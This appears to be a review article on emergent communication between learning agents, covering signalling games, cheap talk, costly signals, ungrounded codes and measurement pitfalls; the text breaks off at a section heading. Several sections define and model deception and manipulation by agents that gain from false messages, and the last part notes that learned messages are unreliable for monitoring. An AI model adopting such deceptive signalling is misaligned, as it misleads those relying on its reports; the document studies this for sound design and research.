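# Honest communication between learning agents: when learned messages become empty or deceptive, and which rewards prevent it

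## What makes a message informative, honest and safe to act on

Machine learning research on honest communication between learning agents borrows much of its theory from economics, philosophy and biology. It examines the signals that artificial agents develop during training, and whether an agent that acts on such a signal ends up better or worse off than it would have without the signal.

The agents learn by reinforcement. Each one observes part of its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned high reward before. When several agents train together, each agent's surroundings include the others, and so keep changing as the others learn. If an agent can also emit symbols that another agent observes, the two may begin to use them. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) stress in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey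 of such experiments, that the symbols start with no meaning or rules of use and acquire both as the agents interact. In the survey's basic experiments all agents share one reward, so a sender gains nothing by misleading anyone. Deception becomes worthwhile only when the rewards differ, but experiments with a shared reward already show how symbols acquire meaning and how they can fail to acquire it.

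### How reward alone produces a code

The philosopher David Lewis described the standard model in 1969 to explain how words could get their meaning by convention. One agent, the sender, sees which of two equally likely states the world is in, 1 or 2, and sends message A or B. Another agent, the receiver, sees the message but not the state, and takes action 1 or 2. Both earn 1 if the action matches the state and 0 if it does not. Without messages, the receiver can only guess, and both earn 0.5 on average. If the sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse, and the receiver acts accordingly, both earn 1.

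Lewis assumed that his players were rational and knew this about each other. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. The game then applies even to agents that understand nothing. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) studied learners that are about as simple as possible. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each message, and each starts with one ball for action 1 and one for action 2. Players make each choice by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn. After a win, each player returns the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind. After a loss, the urns stay the same.

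Suppose the first win comes in state 1, with message A and action 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for action 1 and one for action 2. The chance of winning the next round rises only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.51. In state 2, the sender still draws A and B equally often, but A now leads to the right action only one time in three, while B leads to it one time in two. Wins in state 2 therefore come more often with B, so the chance win with A in state 1 makes B more likely to gain balls in state 2. Argiento and colleagues proved that with probability 1 the share of wins tends to 100 per cent, and that each of the two possible codes emerges half the time.

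In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) measures the information in a message by how far it changes the probabilities of the states. A message carries 0 bits at the start, when it doesn't change them, and 1 bit in a finished code, which is enough to tell which of two equally likely states holds. A message is therefore informative if it changes what a receiver who understands the code should believe. Messages in a finished code are also grounded, meaning that their meanings are tied to things or actions in the agents' environment.

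The same game has another equilibrium, in which the sender chooses its messages without regard to the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, because the receiver would ignore a truthful message and the sender's current messages contain no information about the state. Game theorists call a combination of behaviours with this property a Nash equilibrium, and they call this one babbling.

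The urn learners always escape from babbling, because any slight link between states and messages tends to grow. That result depends on the two states being equally likely. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reviews what happens otherwise, mostly in models of evolution where strategies that earn more than the average spread through a population. When one state is more common, a region of starting points leads to receivers that always take the action suited to that state, whatever they hear. They gain little by listening, since if a state occurs nine times in ten, ignoring the messages already earns 0.9 and a perfect code could add only 0.1. With three or more states, urn learners also have a positive probability of getting stuck in partial codes, where one message covers two states while another state has two messages to itself.

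A learning algorithm can therefore work properly and still end training with a silent channel. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that such a run has converged correctly to one of the equilibria of its game, and that a larger channel will not help. The learners need something to steer them towards the better equilibrium.

### Cheap talk and conflicting interests

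Messages in the Lewis game are cheap talk, which means that they affect the rewards only through what the receiver does, they don't commit either agent to anything, and the receiver cannot check them directly. When sender and receiver want the same action, cheap talk can convey everything the sender knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much it can convey when they want different actions.

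In the standard version of their model, the state is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action y. The receiver's loss is (y − θ)², so it wants the action to match the state. The sender's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it wants the action to be higher than the state by b. The conflict of interest is b, the gap between the action the sender wants and the action best for the receiver.

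Take b = 0.1 and suppose that the receiver believed exact reports. A sender that sees 0.5 would report 0.6 and get precisely the action it wants. A receiver that noticed the habit would subtract 0.1, whereupon the sender would have to add 0.2, and so on until the numbers meant nothing. What can survive is something vaguer. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Their original proof contained some incorrect statements; Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

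With two intervals, the sender reports "low" below some boundary t and "high" above it. The receiver's best reply to each report is the middle of the interval, so the two actions are t/2 and (1 + t)/2. For the sender to have no reason to misreport, it must be indifferent between the reports exactly at the boundary, so its preferred action there, t + b, must lie halfway between the two actions. Solving gives t = 1/2 − 2b. At b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either action. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.3 and does better with "low", while a sender at 0.35 wants 0.45 and does better with "high", so neither has a reason to lie. If the players split the range at 0.5 instead, the actions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and every sender between 0.4 and 0.5 would falsely report "high".

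A code with N intervals can exist only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At b = 0.1, two intervals are possible but three are not, since 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 is 1.2. Halving the conflict b to 0.05 allows three. At b = 0.25, the lower of the two intervals shrinks to zero length, and from that value up only babbling is possible. The number of available symbols is not in the formula, so a larger vocabulary would add synonyms without letting the agents convey more information.

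The sender also suffers from this. Averaged over all states at b = 0.1, the receiver's loss is about 0.083 under babbling and 0.031 with two messages, and the sender's loss is 0.01 higher in each case. Exact reporting would reduce the receiver's loss to zero and the sender's to 0.01, so even the sender would prefer full honesty before seeing the state. But the receiver knows that the sender would exaggerate after seeing the state, so full honesty isn't possible. The situation is different for a sender that can commit beforehand, which economists study as persuasion.

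### What equilibria leave open

This analysis shows which arrangements would hold if agents were already in them, but not which ones they would reach by learning. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) stress this difference in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, and trained neural networks on a related game to see how they behave in practice.

Learning can fall short of the best equilibrium, as the stuck codes above show, but it can also sustain communication that no equilibrium supports. Huttegger and colleagues discuss a game that can be pictured as a request for help. The sender is in need with probability 0.4. It can ask for help or stay quiet, and neither choice directly changes its payoff. The receiver can help or refuse. A sender in need earns 1 if it gets help and 0 if not. A sender not in need earns 1 with help and 0.8 without, so it also prefers help. The receiver earns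 1 for helping a sender in need or refusing one that is not, and 0 otherwise.

Honest asking is not an equilibrium here, since a sender whose requests always succeed would do better to ask every time. The only equilibria are babbling ones in which the receiver never helps. Yet in a small simulated population, where successful strategies spread by copying and new ones appear rarely, the agents spent 57 per cent of the time signalling perfectly and only 19 per cent in equilibrium. Moving from silence to honest asking raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and the receiver's from 0.6 to 1. Constant asking spreads less readily because it raises the sender's average only from 0.88 to 1. Perfect signalling becomes less common as the population grows.

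Even in games where the two sides want exactly opposite things, some simulated populations never settle, and their messages carry some information along the way. Garrido-Merchán's claim that an informative protocol which is not an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture" is therefore too strong as a prediction about any particular run, though it fairly describes the direction in which the incentives push. A designer who sees honest messages halfway through training can't assume they will stay honest.

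### Why a costly signal can stay honest

If free messages invite exaggeration, one possible remedy is to penalize sending them. In biology, this idea goes back to Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in 1975 that signals such as the peacock's train are reliable because they are a handicap that only a high-quality male can bear. Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model seemed to support him, but Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that it did not. In Grafen's model, the same increase in display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. This difference keeps the weaker male from copying, regardless of how much the display harms honest males.

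The request for help shows why. A sender that doesn't need help gains 0.2 from a false request, the difference between 1 and 0.8. A fee of 0.3 on every request therefore stops the lies, while a sender in need still asks, because help is worth 1 to it. If the fee applies only to senders that don't need help, it deters lying just as well, and honest senders lose nothing. Senders in need could even receive a small bonus for asking. The flat fee has one practical advantage, because nobody has to find out who lied before charging it.

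Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved in general that the cost honest signallers pay at equilibrium does not affect whether the equilibrium is stable, and that this cost can be zero or negative. An experiment by Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, supports this. In it, 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game for a prize of 1,200 forints. The experimenters separately varied what an honest high-quality sender paid for the strong signal (100 forints, nothing, or minus 100) and how much more the strong signal cost each type than the weak one. In the condition where theory predicts honesty, the extra cost was 1,500 forints for low-quality senders, which was more than the prize, and 200 for high-quality ones. The extra cost affected how reliable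 the signals were far more than the price honest senders paid, and honesty was very high even when they received money for signalling.

A large enough penalty makes honesty an equilibrium, but learners may still not reach it. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* simulates 1,000 random versions of a parent-and-child game in which costly honest signalling was an equilibrium, each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, only a very small share of starting populations reached that equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues describe a partly honest outcome that evolving populations reach more easily, which arises when the cost is too low for full honesty. For instance, with a fee of 0.1, the help game has an equilibrium in which senders without need ask two times in three and the receiver grants half of all requests. This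 leaves the sender better off than under silence and the receiver no better or worse off.

### Four properties that come apart

Communication can be good in four different ways: the message is informative, it is honest, both sides benefit, and neither side could exploit the other. The help game, with its free messages restored, is enough to distinguish them.

| Sender's behaviour | Receiver's behaviour | Sender's average reward | Receiver's average reward |
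|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | Never helps | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Asks only when in need | Helps when asked | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Asks when in need, and half the time when not | Helps when asked | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Always asks | Helps when asked | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A sender is honest if it uses each message only in the states that the receiver takes it to indicate. The sender that asks only when in need is honest, and so is the sender in Crawford and Sobel's two-interval code, whose messages are vague but never false. The sender that also asks half the time when it is not in need is not honest, since three in seven of its requests are false. Its requests are still informative because they raise the probability of need from 0.4 to about 0.57, which is enough to make helping the receiver's best reply. Both sides also earn more than they would without communication. Messages can therefore be informative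 and benefit both sides even when many of them are false, so a rise in everyone's reward does not prove that the sender is honest.

A deceptive message benefits the sender by giving the receiver a false belief. This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, so it applies even to a sender as simple as a pair of urns. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception in AI systems similarly, by how a signal affects the receiver's belief and action and whether the sender stands to gain. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes a similar definition from research on animals, because nobody yet knows whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Chen and colleagues compare the receiver's belief with the sender's own belief and allow that the receiver's belief might happen to be true, whereas the definition here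 requires it to be false. In the games above, the sender always sees the state, so the two comparisons agree.

When the sender always asks for help, its message carries no information. The receiver keeps helping only because it still interprets the message by the old code. It now earns 0.40, less than the 0.60 it would earn with no messages. This is manipulation, meaning information transfer or influence that leaves one side worse off than it would be with no communication.

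A receiver can also manipulate a sender, even when every message is true. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that if a sender's code is fixed, the receiver can learn to read it perfectly and use it purely for its own benefit. If the two sides' interests differ enough, the sender then does worse than if it had stayed silent. This case would look like a complete success on a measure that counts only the information transferred. The researchers use the word "communication" only for cases in which both sides gain.

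Exploitability is the easiest of the four to miss because it can't be seen in the messages. An arrangement is exploitable if one side can change its behaviour to profit from the other's messages or trust, leaving the other worse off than with no communication. The honest code in the table is informative and gives both sides nearly the best reward they can get. But if the sender starts asking for help every time, the reward of a receiver that keeps trusting it falls from 1.00 to 0.40. A receiver that is still learning will eventually stop helping, which returns both sides to the outcome without communication, but one whose training has ended can't adapt.

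Goal specification removes the incentive to lie by changing what the agents are rewarded for. For example, if a sender that doesn't need help received the sum of both agents' rewards, it would get 1.8 by staying quiet and only 1 by successfully asking for help. An added constraint leaves the sender's goal unchanged but deducts reward for its messages, limits them or prohibits them. With a fine of 0.3 for every false request, for instance, the sender would still want the help but would no longer gain by lying to get it.

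## Cooperating agents whose codes solve the task but carry the wrong meaning

Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, trained simulated agents that each received the sum of all agents' rewards, so none could gain by misleading a partner. The agents learned to communicate, but many of their codes were not the kind the researchers wanted, and the researchers had to make several changes to the experiment to get codes that a person could read.

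### Three unwanted codes in a simulated world

The agents move around a flat space that contains coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, which consists of an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a landmark's position, and the agent that should perform the action. This is often another agent. For instance, the red agent's goal may be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark. The blue agent can't see this goal, so the red agent must communicate it. At every time step, each agent can broadcast one of 20 symbols to all the others or stay silent. In the main experiments, the agents can't see each other, so they can't communicate by pointing.

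All the agents run copies of one neural network, which is trained to raise the total reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a sender's only feedback is whether the reward went up or down. Mordatch and Abbeel instead made the whole simulation differentiable, including the communication channel. They could then calculate how a slight change in a message would alter everyone's later reward, and adjust the sender accordingly. A choice of one symbol out of 20 can't change slightly, so during training they replaced it with a weighted blend of symbols. In testing, the agents sent single symbols and averaged a reward of −0.39. Without communication, they averaged −0.92, and the best they could do was head for the middle of the landmarks.

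OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017), a post by the project's researchers, describes three kinds of code they had to eliminate. In one, the agents used a single symbol and spaced it out with silences, like Morse code. The researchers added a small penalty for every utterance and a preference for finishing the task quickly. The agents then used the channel more concisely and developed a larger vocabulary.

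Agents with many symbols available tended to use one word for a whole sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". With three agents, two actions and three landmarks, 18 such words cover every case, which is within the limit of 20. Separate words for each agent, action and landmark would require only eight. Researchers call a code with reusable parts compositional, and its advantage grows as the world gets larger. With ten agents, ten actions and ten landmarks, it needs 30 words, while the one-word code needs 1,000. Mordatch and Abbeel tried lowering the limit on the number of symbols, but training got stuck in codes that merged different concepts. They therefore kept the limit at 20 and added a reward for using words that were already popular. If a symbol accounts for a share p of all utterances so far, each use of it adds about log p to the reward. This is −0.7 for a symbol that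 makes up half of all utterances and −4.6 for one that makes up a hundredth, so using rare symbols reduces the reward more and they tend to disappear.

The agents also invented words like "top-most" and "left-most", which picked out landmarks by their position on a common map. These words worked, but they could have failed in a world with a different layout. The researchers gave each agent its own coordinates, centred on itself and rotated at random. The agents then no longer shared a top-most landmark, but they still saw the same colours, and they switched to naming landmarks by colour.

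The penalty per utterance and the bonus for popular words changed the reward. Both are added constraints that only discourage certain messages. The private coordinates changed the environment so that the unwanted code stopped working altogether. Changing the environment is more dependable where it is possible, since agents may still gain by sending discouraged messages. But the designer first has to discover which feature of the environment the code relies on. Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded the agents for correctly predicting each other's goals from the messages. This encourages clear statements and is related to later methods that reward a sender for its influence on the receiver.

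With these measures in place, the agents formed separate symbols for actions, for landmark colours and, in larger groups, for one another. The symbol for "go to" usually came first, so the listener could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it heard which one to visit. When there was only one landmark, the agents formed no word for it because the context made it clear.

The codes that the researchers rejected were informative and honest, and they benefited all the agents. But people found them hard to read, and they would have worked poorly in a larger or differently arranged world. Neither defect lowered the agents' reward, so training did not correct either one until the researchers intervened.

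### Structure that appeared only under restrictions

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) measured how badly such codes can transfer to new cases. In its game, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or filled. A questioner can't see the object but knows which two of its three attributes to report. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the two values. Both agents earn 1 if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the objects and were tested on the rest.

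When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, like an entry in a codebook, and the questioner reported whichever attributes it needed. For example, symbol 14 followed by 31 stood for a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. Objects the agents had never seen had no entry in this codebook. The agents got both attributes right for 25.6 per cent of these objects, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing.

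The researchers then allowed the questioner three symbols and the answerer 12, exactly enough for a readable language with one symbol for each attribute and each value, but the agents used the symbols differently. The questioner's first symbol told the answerer which pair of attributes it needed. The answerer used its two symbols jointly to indicate one of the 16 possible combinations, so the second had no meaning apart from the first. Accuracy on new objects rose to only 38.5 per cent.

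A structured language appeared when Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so it had to answer a question about colour the same way in both. Each symbol then had a stable meaning for a given question, and accuracy on new objects reached 74.4 per cent. In all three versions, the agents were right about every object they had trained on, so a designer could not have distinguished the codebook from the language by looking only at the training reward.

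Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, found weaknesses in this test. Results varied a lot between training runs and choices of test objects, which the original study didn't report. Agents could also pass too easily with a half-structured code. If they have one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled", they can describe a filled red triangle they have never seen, even though they have no word for red. Cogswell and colleagues therefore withheld every object with certain pairs of values, such as all the solid red ones, and averaged over 16 runs. On this harder test, erasing the answerer's memory made little difference, which suggests that the small vocabulary was mainly responsible for the earlier result.

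They also encouraged structure without restricting the channel, by training five questioners and five answerers together and regularly resetting one of each to a random starting state. The reset agents had to learn the existing code from the others, which favoured codes that are easy to learn. In the best configuration, accuracy on the harder test rose from 13 to 46 per cent, so the agents still failed on more than half of the new combinations. It didn't matter much whether the researchers reset the oldest, the worst or random agents.

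### Agents that could communicate about noise

It is fairly easy to check what a symbol refers to in Kottur's game, because the attributes are separate inputs, but this is harder with photographs. In a referential game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues introduced, the sender sees two photographs and is told which one is the target. It sends one symbol to the receiver, which sees the photographs in random order and must pick the target. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the receiver picks correctly. The two photographs always show different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, so one might expect the symbols to become names for kinds of thing.

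Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the experiment with 100 symbols and tested the trained agents on random numbers in place of the photograph data. The agents picked the right noise 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lazaridou and colleagues had also designed a harder version of the game, in which the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet from the sender. This was meant to make the agents communicate about beavers rather than about details of one picture. Agents trained on this version scored 87 per cent on noise and 83 per cent on new examples of the game.

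The researchers also calculated how similar each agent's internal representations of any two photographs were, and compared the pattern of similarities across agents. In the simpler game, the sender's and receiver's patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the pattern in the original image data, which came from a network trained to recognize objects. The agents had come to represent the pictures almost identically to each other, and quite differently from that network. For instance, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original data and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the original data and 0.94 in the sender.

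When Bouchacourt and Baroni switched which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. This suggests that a symbol marked some difference between the two images, as "the darker one" would, rather than naming anything in them. Such messages depend on the input and are useful to the receiver, so they are grounded in a weak sense. But it would be a mistake to label a symbol "beaver" because it often accompanied beavers.

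### Why reconstruction favours meaning and selection need not

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of how a code can succeed while ignoring what the inputs have in common. When there are fewer messages than inputs, some inputs have to share a message. The paper calls a code semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than inputs in general. More exactly, the expected squared distance between two random inputs that share a message, with each message weighted by how often the sender uses it, must be smaller than the expected squared distance between two random inputs from the whole set. Equivalently, the average variance of the inputs within a message must be smaller than the variance of all inputs.

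Whether training favours such codes depends on what the receiver has to do. In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees only the message and must produce a copy of the input. The loss, which the agents try to minimize, is the squared distance between the copy and the original. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For any fixed sender, the receiver's best guess on hearing a message is the average of all the inputs that the message stands for.
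2. With this guess, the expected loss for a message equals the variance of its inputs.
3. The total loss is therefore the average variance within messages, and the best sender is the one that makes this as small as possible.
4. If the sender could use at least one code whose average variance within messages is below the overall variance, the best code must be below it too. Every optimal code is then semantically consistent.

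In a discrimination game, the receiver sees the message together with several candidates, one of which is the sender's input. It assigns each candidate a probability, and the loss is smaller the more probability it gives to the right one. Here the argument goes differently:

1. The best receiver rules out every candidate for which the sender would have sent another message, and divides the probability equally among those that remain.
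2. The loss then depends only on how many candidates remain. With one wrong candidate, it is log 2 if that candidate shares the target's message and zero if it does not.
3. Two independently drawn inputs share a message with a probability equal to the sum of the squared message frequencies, so the average loss is log 2 times this sum.
4. This quantity is smallest when the sender uses all messages equally often. It doesn't depend on which inputs share a message, so any grouping into equal parts is optimal, even a random one.

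Ben Zion and colleagues illustrate this with the whole numbers from −6 to 6, except zero. All 12 are equally likely, and the sender has six messages. Their example code gives each number the same message as its negative. The table compares this code with two others.

| Numbers that share a message | Correct choices between two candidates | Average squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and likewise for the negative numbers | 91.7% | 0.25 |
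| Opposites: 1 and −1, 2 and −2, and so on | 91.7% | 15.17 |
| Uneven: all six negative numbers together, 5 and 6 together, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 each alone | 84.7% | 1.50 |

With the neighbours code or the opposites code, the wrong candidate shares the target's message one time in six. The receiver then has to guess and is wrong half the time, so it fails in one case out of 12. The two codes differ in how well they allow reconstruction. A receiver that hears the message for 5 and 6 guesses 5.5 and is off by 0.5. A receiver that hears the message for 5 and −5 does best to guess 0, as it would with no message. The discrimination game can even give a higher score to the code that is worse for reconstruction. The uneven code keeps similar numbers together and allows much better reconstruction than the opposites code, but it scores worse when the receiver has to choose between candidates, because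 it uses one message half the time.

The example also exposes a weakness of the definition. A person could easily describe the opposites code, since each message gives the size of the number without its sign. The code counts as inconsistent only because 5 and −5 are far apart on the number line. Ben Zion and colleagues state that they assume distance between inputs reflects difference in meaning. A reconstruction game therefore ensures that messages carry the intended meaning only if the designer has chosen a measure of distance that captures it. Comparing raw pixels may not do this for photographs. The definition is also lenient, since it accepts any code that does slightly better than random grouping and any code that gives each input its own message.

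The researchers tested the theory on two sets of images: Shapes, where each image contains one object of random shape, colour and position, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Messages consisted of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. To measure consistency, they compared the variance among images that shared a message with the variance expected if the same number of images had been assigned to each message at random. They also tested how often each pair of agents could pick the target out of 41 candidates. For reconstruction agents, they counted the candidate closest to the receiver's copy as the pair's choice.

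| Images | Training objective | Variance within messages, relative to random assignment | Correct choices among 41 candidates | Different messages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 48% lower | 32% | 307 |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 18% lower | 62% | 252 |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | 64% lower | 88% | 2,524 |
| MNIST | Discrimination | 31% lower | 79% | 402 |

As the theory predicts, agents trained on reconstruction developed more consistent codes on both datasets. On Shapes, however, they picked out the target only about half as often as agents trained to do so. On MNIST they did at least as well, and their messages identified the digit almost perfectly, even though they were trained without digit labels.

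Other results fit the theory less well. Discrimination agents should benefit from using as many messages as possible, equally often, yet they used fewer than the reconstruction agents did, and far fewer on MNIST. Their codes were also more consistent than random ones, which the theory allows but does not predict. The proofs describe the best possible codes, which training may not find. They also assume that the receiver can compute any function, but real networks are limited, and treating similar images alike may be easier for them. In addition, all the agents used an image encoder pretrained to reconstruct images, so even the discrimination agents started with some information about which images are similar. The researchers also proved a related result, for receivers of limited complexity, about the stricter property that similar messages should have similar meanings, but their experiments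 on that property were inconclusive.

The result for discrimination also assumes that the wrong candidates are drawn independently at random. Ben Zion and colleagues show that the choice of candidates can change what the best messages convey. If the wrong candidates always show a different digit from the target, the sender does well to use one message for all images of the same digit. If they always show the same digit as the target, the sender does better with messages that convey little about the digit and distinguish one handwritten 7 from another.

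Ben Zion and colleagues present their theory as support for the finding about noise, but the theory matches that experiment only loosely. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, the sender saw both images and could compare them in its message, whereas in the theory it sees only the target. The photographs in each pair also always showed different kinds of thing, which according to the theory should have encouraged the agents to name those kinds. The theory does establish that success at picking out a target is poor evidence of what a message means, and the experiment with noise is a striking example.

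Reconstruction can also be added to another task. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), Lin, Huh and colleagues proposed training each agent to compress its observation into a short message from which it can rebuild the main features of what it saw. The agent broadcasts this message, and the others learn from the task's reward how to act on it. Although the agents train separately, they outperformed several alternatives on tasks that are nearly unsolvable without communication. The method links messages to the environment before any agent has learned to use them, whereas agents that start with random symbols often end up ignoring the channel. Two agents may still use different symbols for the same thing, and because the messages summarize what the sender sees, they may leave out a small detail that matters greatly to the receiver.

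### Codes that work with only one partner

Two studies from 2025 show that agents that always succeed together may still understand messages differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Lewis game in which the agents take turns as sender and receiver. Both agents always receive the same reward, but the sender can't see what the receiver does, and neither knows in advance which action suits which state. The researchers intended this as a simple model of partners that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

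Suppose a red light calls for opening a switch and a green light for closing it. The first agent sends "ba" when it sees red, and the second agent responds by opening the switch. When they change roles, the second agent sends "ba" when it sees green, and the first agent closes the switch. They succeed every time, although they respond to "ba" in opposite ways. Neither can detect this, because they share only the signal and the reward. If the first agent assumed that its partner understood "ba" as it does, it would conclude that a red light calls for closing the switch.

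Two agents played this game in 1,000 separate runs, and the average reward reached the maximum of 1. In about 40 per cent of the runs, the receiver almost always did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal, and in another 40 per cent it almost never did. This difference mattered once a third agent joined. If a newcomer sends "ba" to the pair in the example, one partner closes the switch and the other opens it, so no single use of the signal works with both. After 10,000 more rounds, the average reward across all runs was only 0.80. Groups that started with three agents, all interacting with each other, reached 0.99 and returned to that level after a fourth joined. If two of the three never met during training, the misunderstandings came back.

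These agents were simple learners that kept a running total of the rewards each signal had brought. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, found the same problem in neural networks. Two agents search a small grid that contains two food items. Each agent can see the value of only one item, and they earn a reward only if they pick up the more valuable item at the same moment. They can't see each other, but each can send one of four symbols at every step. Pairs that had trained together succeeded in 98.7 per cent of games, but agents paired with an exact copy of themselves succeeded in only 6.5 per cent. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own.

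Training agents with copies of themselves solved the problem. Success with a copy rose to 96.8 per cent, while success with the partner fell slightly to the same figure. Training in groups of three worked nearly as well, with 97.7 per cent success between different agents and 94.4 per cent between copies. Mordatch and Abbeel may have avoided the problem because their agents were all copies of one network, so each had to interpret the same code it used. However, more partners do not always produce a common language. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each only with its two neighbours and itself, success was lower between agents that were further apart.

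This kind of misunderstanding can leave an agent with a false belief, such as the wrong idea of what a red light means. The messages that caused it were not deceptive, because the sender gained nothing from the error. A shared reward removes the motive to deceive a partner, but agents can earn it with any messages that work for the partners and tasks they meet in training. A designer who wants the messages to have a particular meaning has to build that requirement into the training, then test the agents with new objects, noise and unfamiliar partners.

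## Rewards for sending and heeding messages

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), pairs of trained agents sent messages that predicted the sender's next action but had almost no effect on the receiver's actions. A designer who looked only at the messages would have concluded that the agents were communicating.

### Signals without a listener

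In each round of the game, both agents see two tables of random payoffs, one for each agent. Each agent sends a message, then both act at the same time, and their two actions together determine the payoff each receives from its own table. Their interests agree in some rounds and clash in others. When the tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents learned no code and adapted to each other's habits instead. When the tables changed every round, the messages became linked to the sender's actions.

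Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages vary with what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a receiver's behaviour varies with the messages. One measure of signalling is speaker consistency:

speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the sender sends message m and then takes action a, p(a) is the share in which it takes action a, and p(m) is the share in which it sends message m. The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, and it is zero if messages and actions are unrelated.

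To measure listening, the researchers proposed the causal influence of communication. This measure applies the same formula to the sender's message and the receiver's action, but the experimenter finds the probabilities by intervention, keeping everything else in a round fixed, swapping in each alternative message, and recording how the receiver's action probabilities change. In the invented example below, the sender uses messages A and B equally often, and each agent has two actions.

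| Agent | Takes action 1 after A | Takes action 1 after B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 80% | 20% | Speaker consistency 0.19 |
| Receiver that ignores messages | 70% | 70% | Causal influence 0 |
| Receiver that heeds messages | 90% | 50% | Causal influence 0.10 |

Holding the round fixed is essential. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always makes the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to the same announcement is action 1 in half the rounds and action 2 in the other half. Although the receiver heeds every message, its actions look unrelated to the messages when averaged over many rounds.

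The next table gives the results for games with two, four and eight actions per agent. The published causal influence figures are offset by the logarithm of the number of messages, so a figure equal to that logarithm means "no effect". The last row subtracts this offset.

| Measure and training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
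| Speaker consistency, receiver given random messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Speaker consistency, message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Causal influence above "no effect", normal training | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Replacing every message with a random one during training left speaker consistency about the same, and the agents earned as much reward as before. The link between messages and actions therefore can't have developed because it was useful. It came from the design of the network, which used the same layers to choose both actions and messages. Those layers had to distinguish situations that called for different actions, so even an untrained message output tended to give different messages in those situations. Most of the link disappeared when separate networks chose the actions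 and messages.

The receivers had little reason to listen, because they could already see the sender's payoffs. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action and found that they were almost as accurate without the agent's message. An observer who could not see the payoffs might still learn something from such messages. But relying on them for monitoring would be risky, since nothing in the reward keeps an agent's messages linked to its actions.

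Turning off the channel after training is also a poor test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages it used to receive were meaningless. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without, and also measuring causal influence.

### Why neither agent moves first

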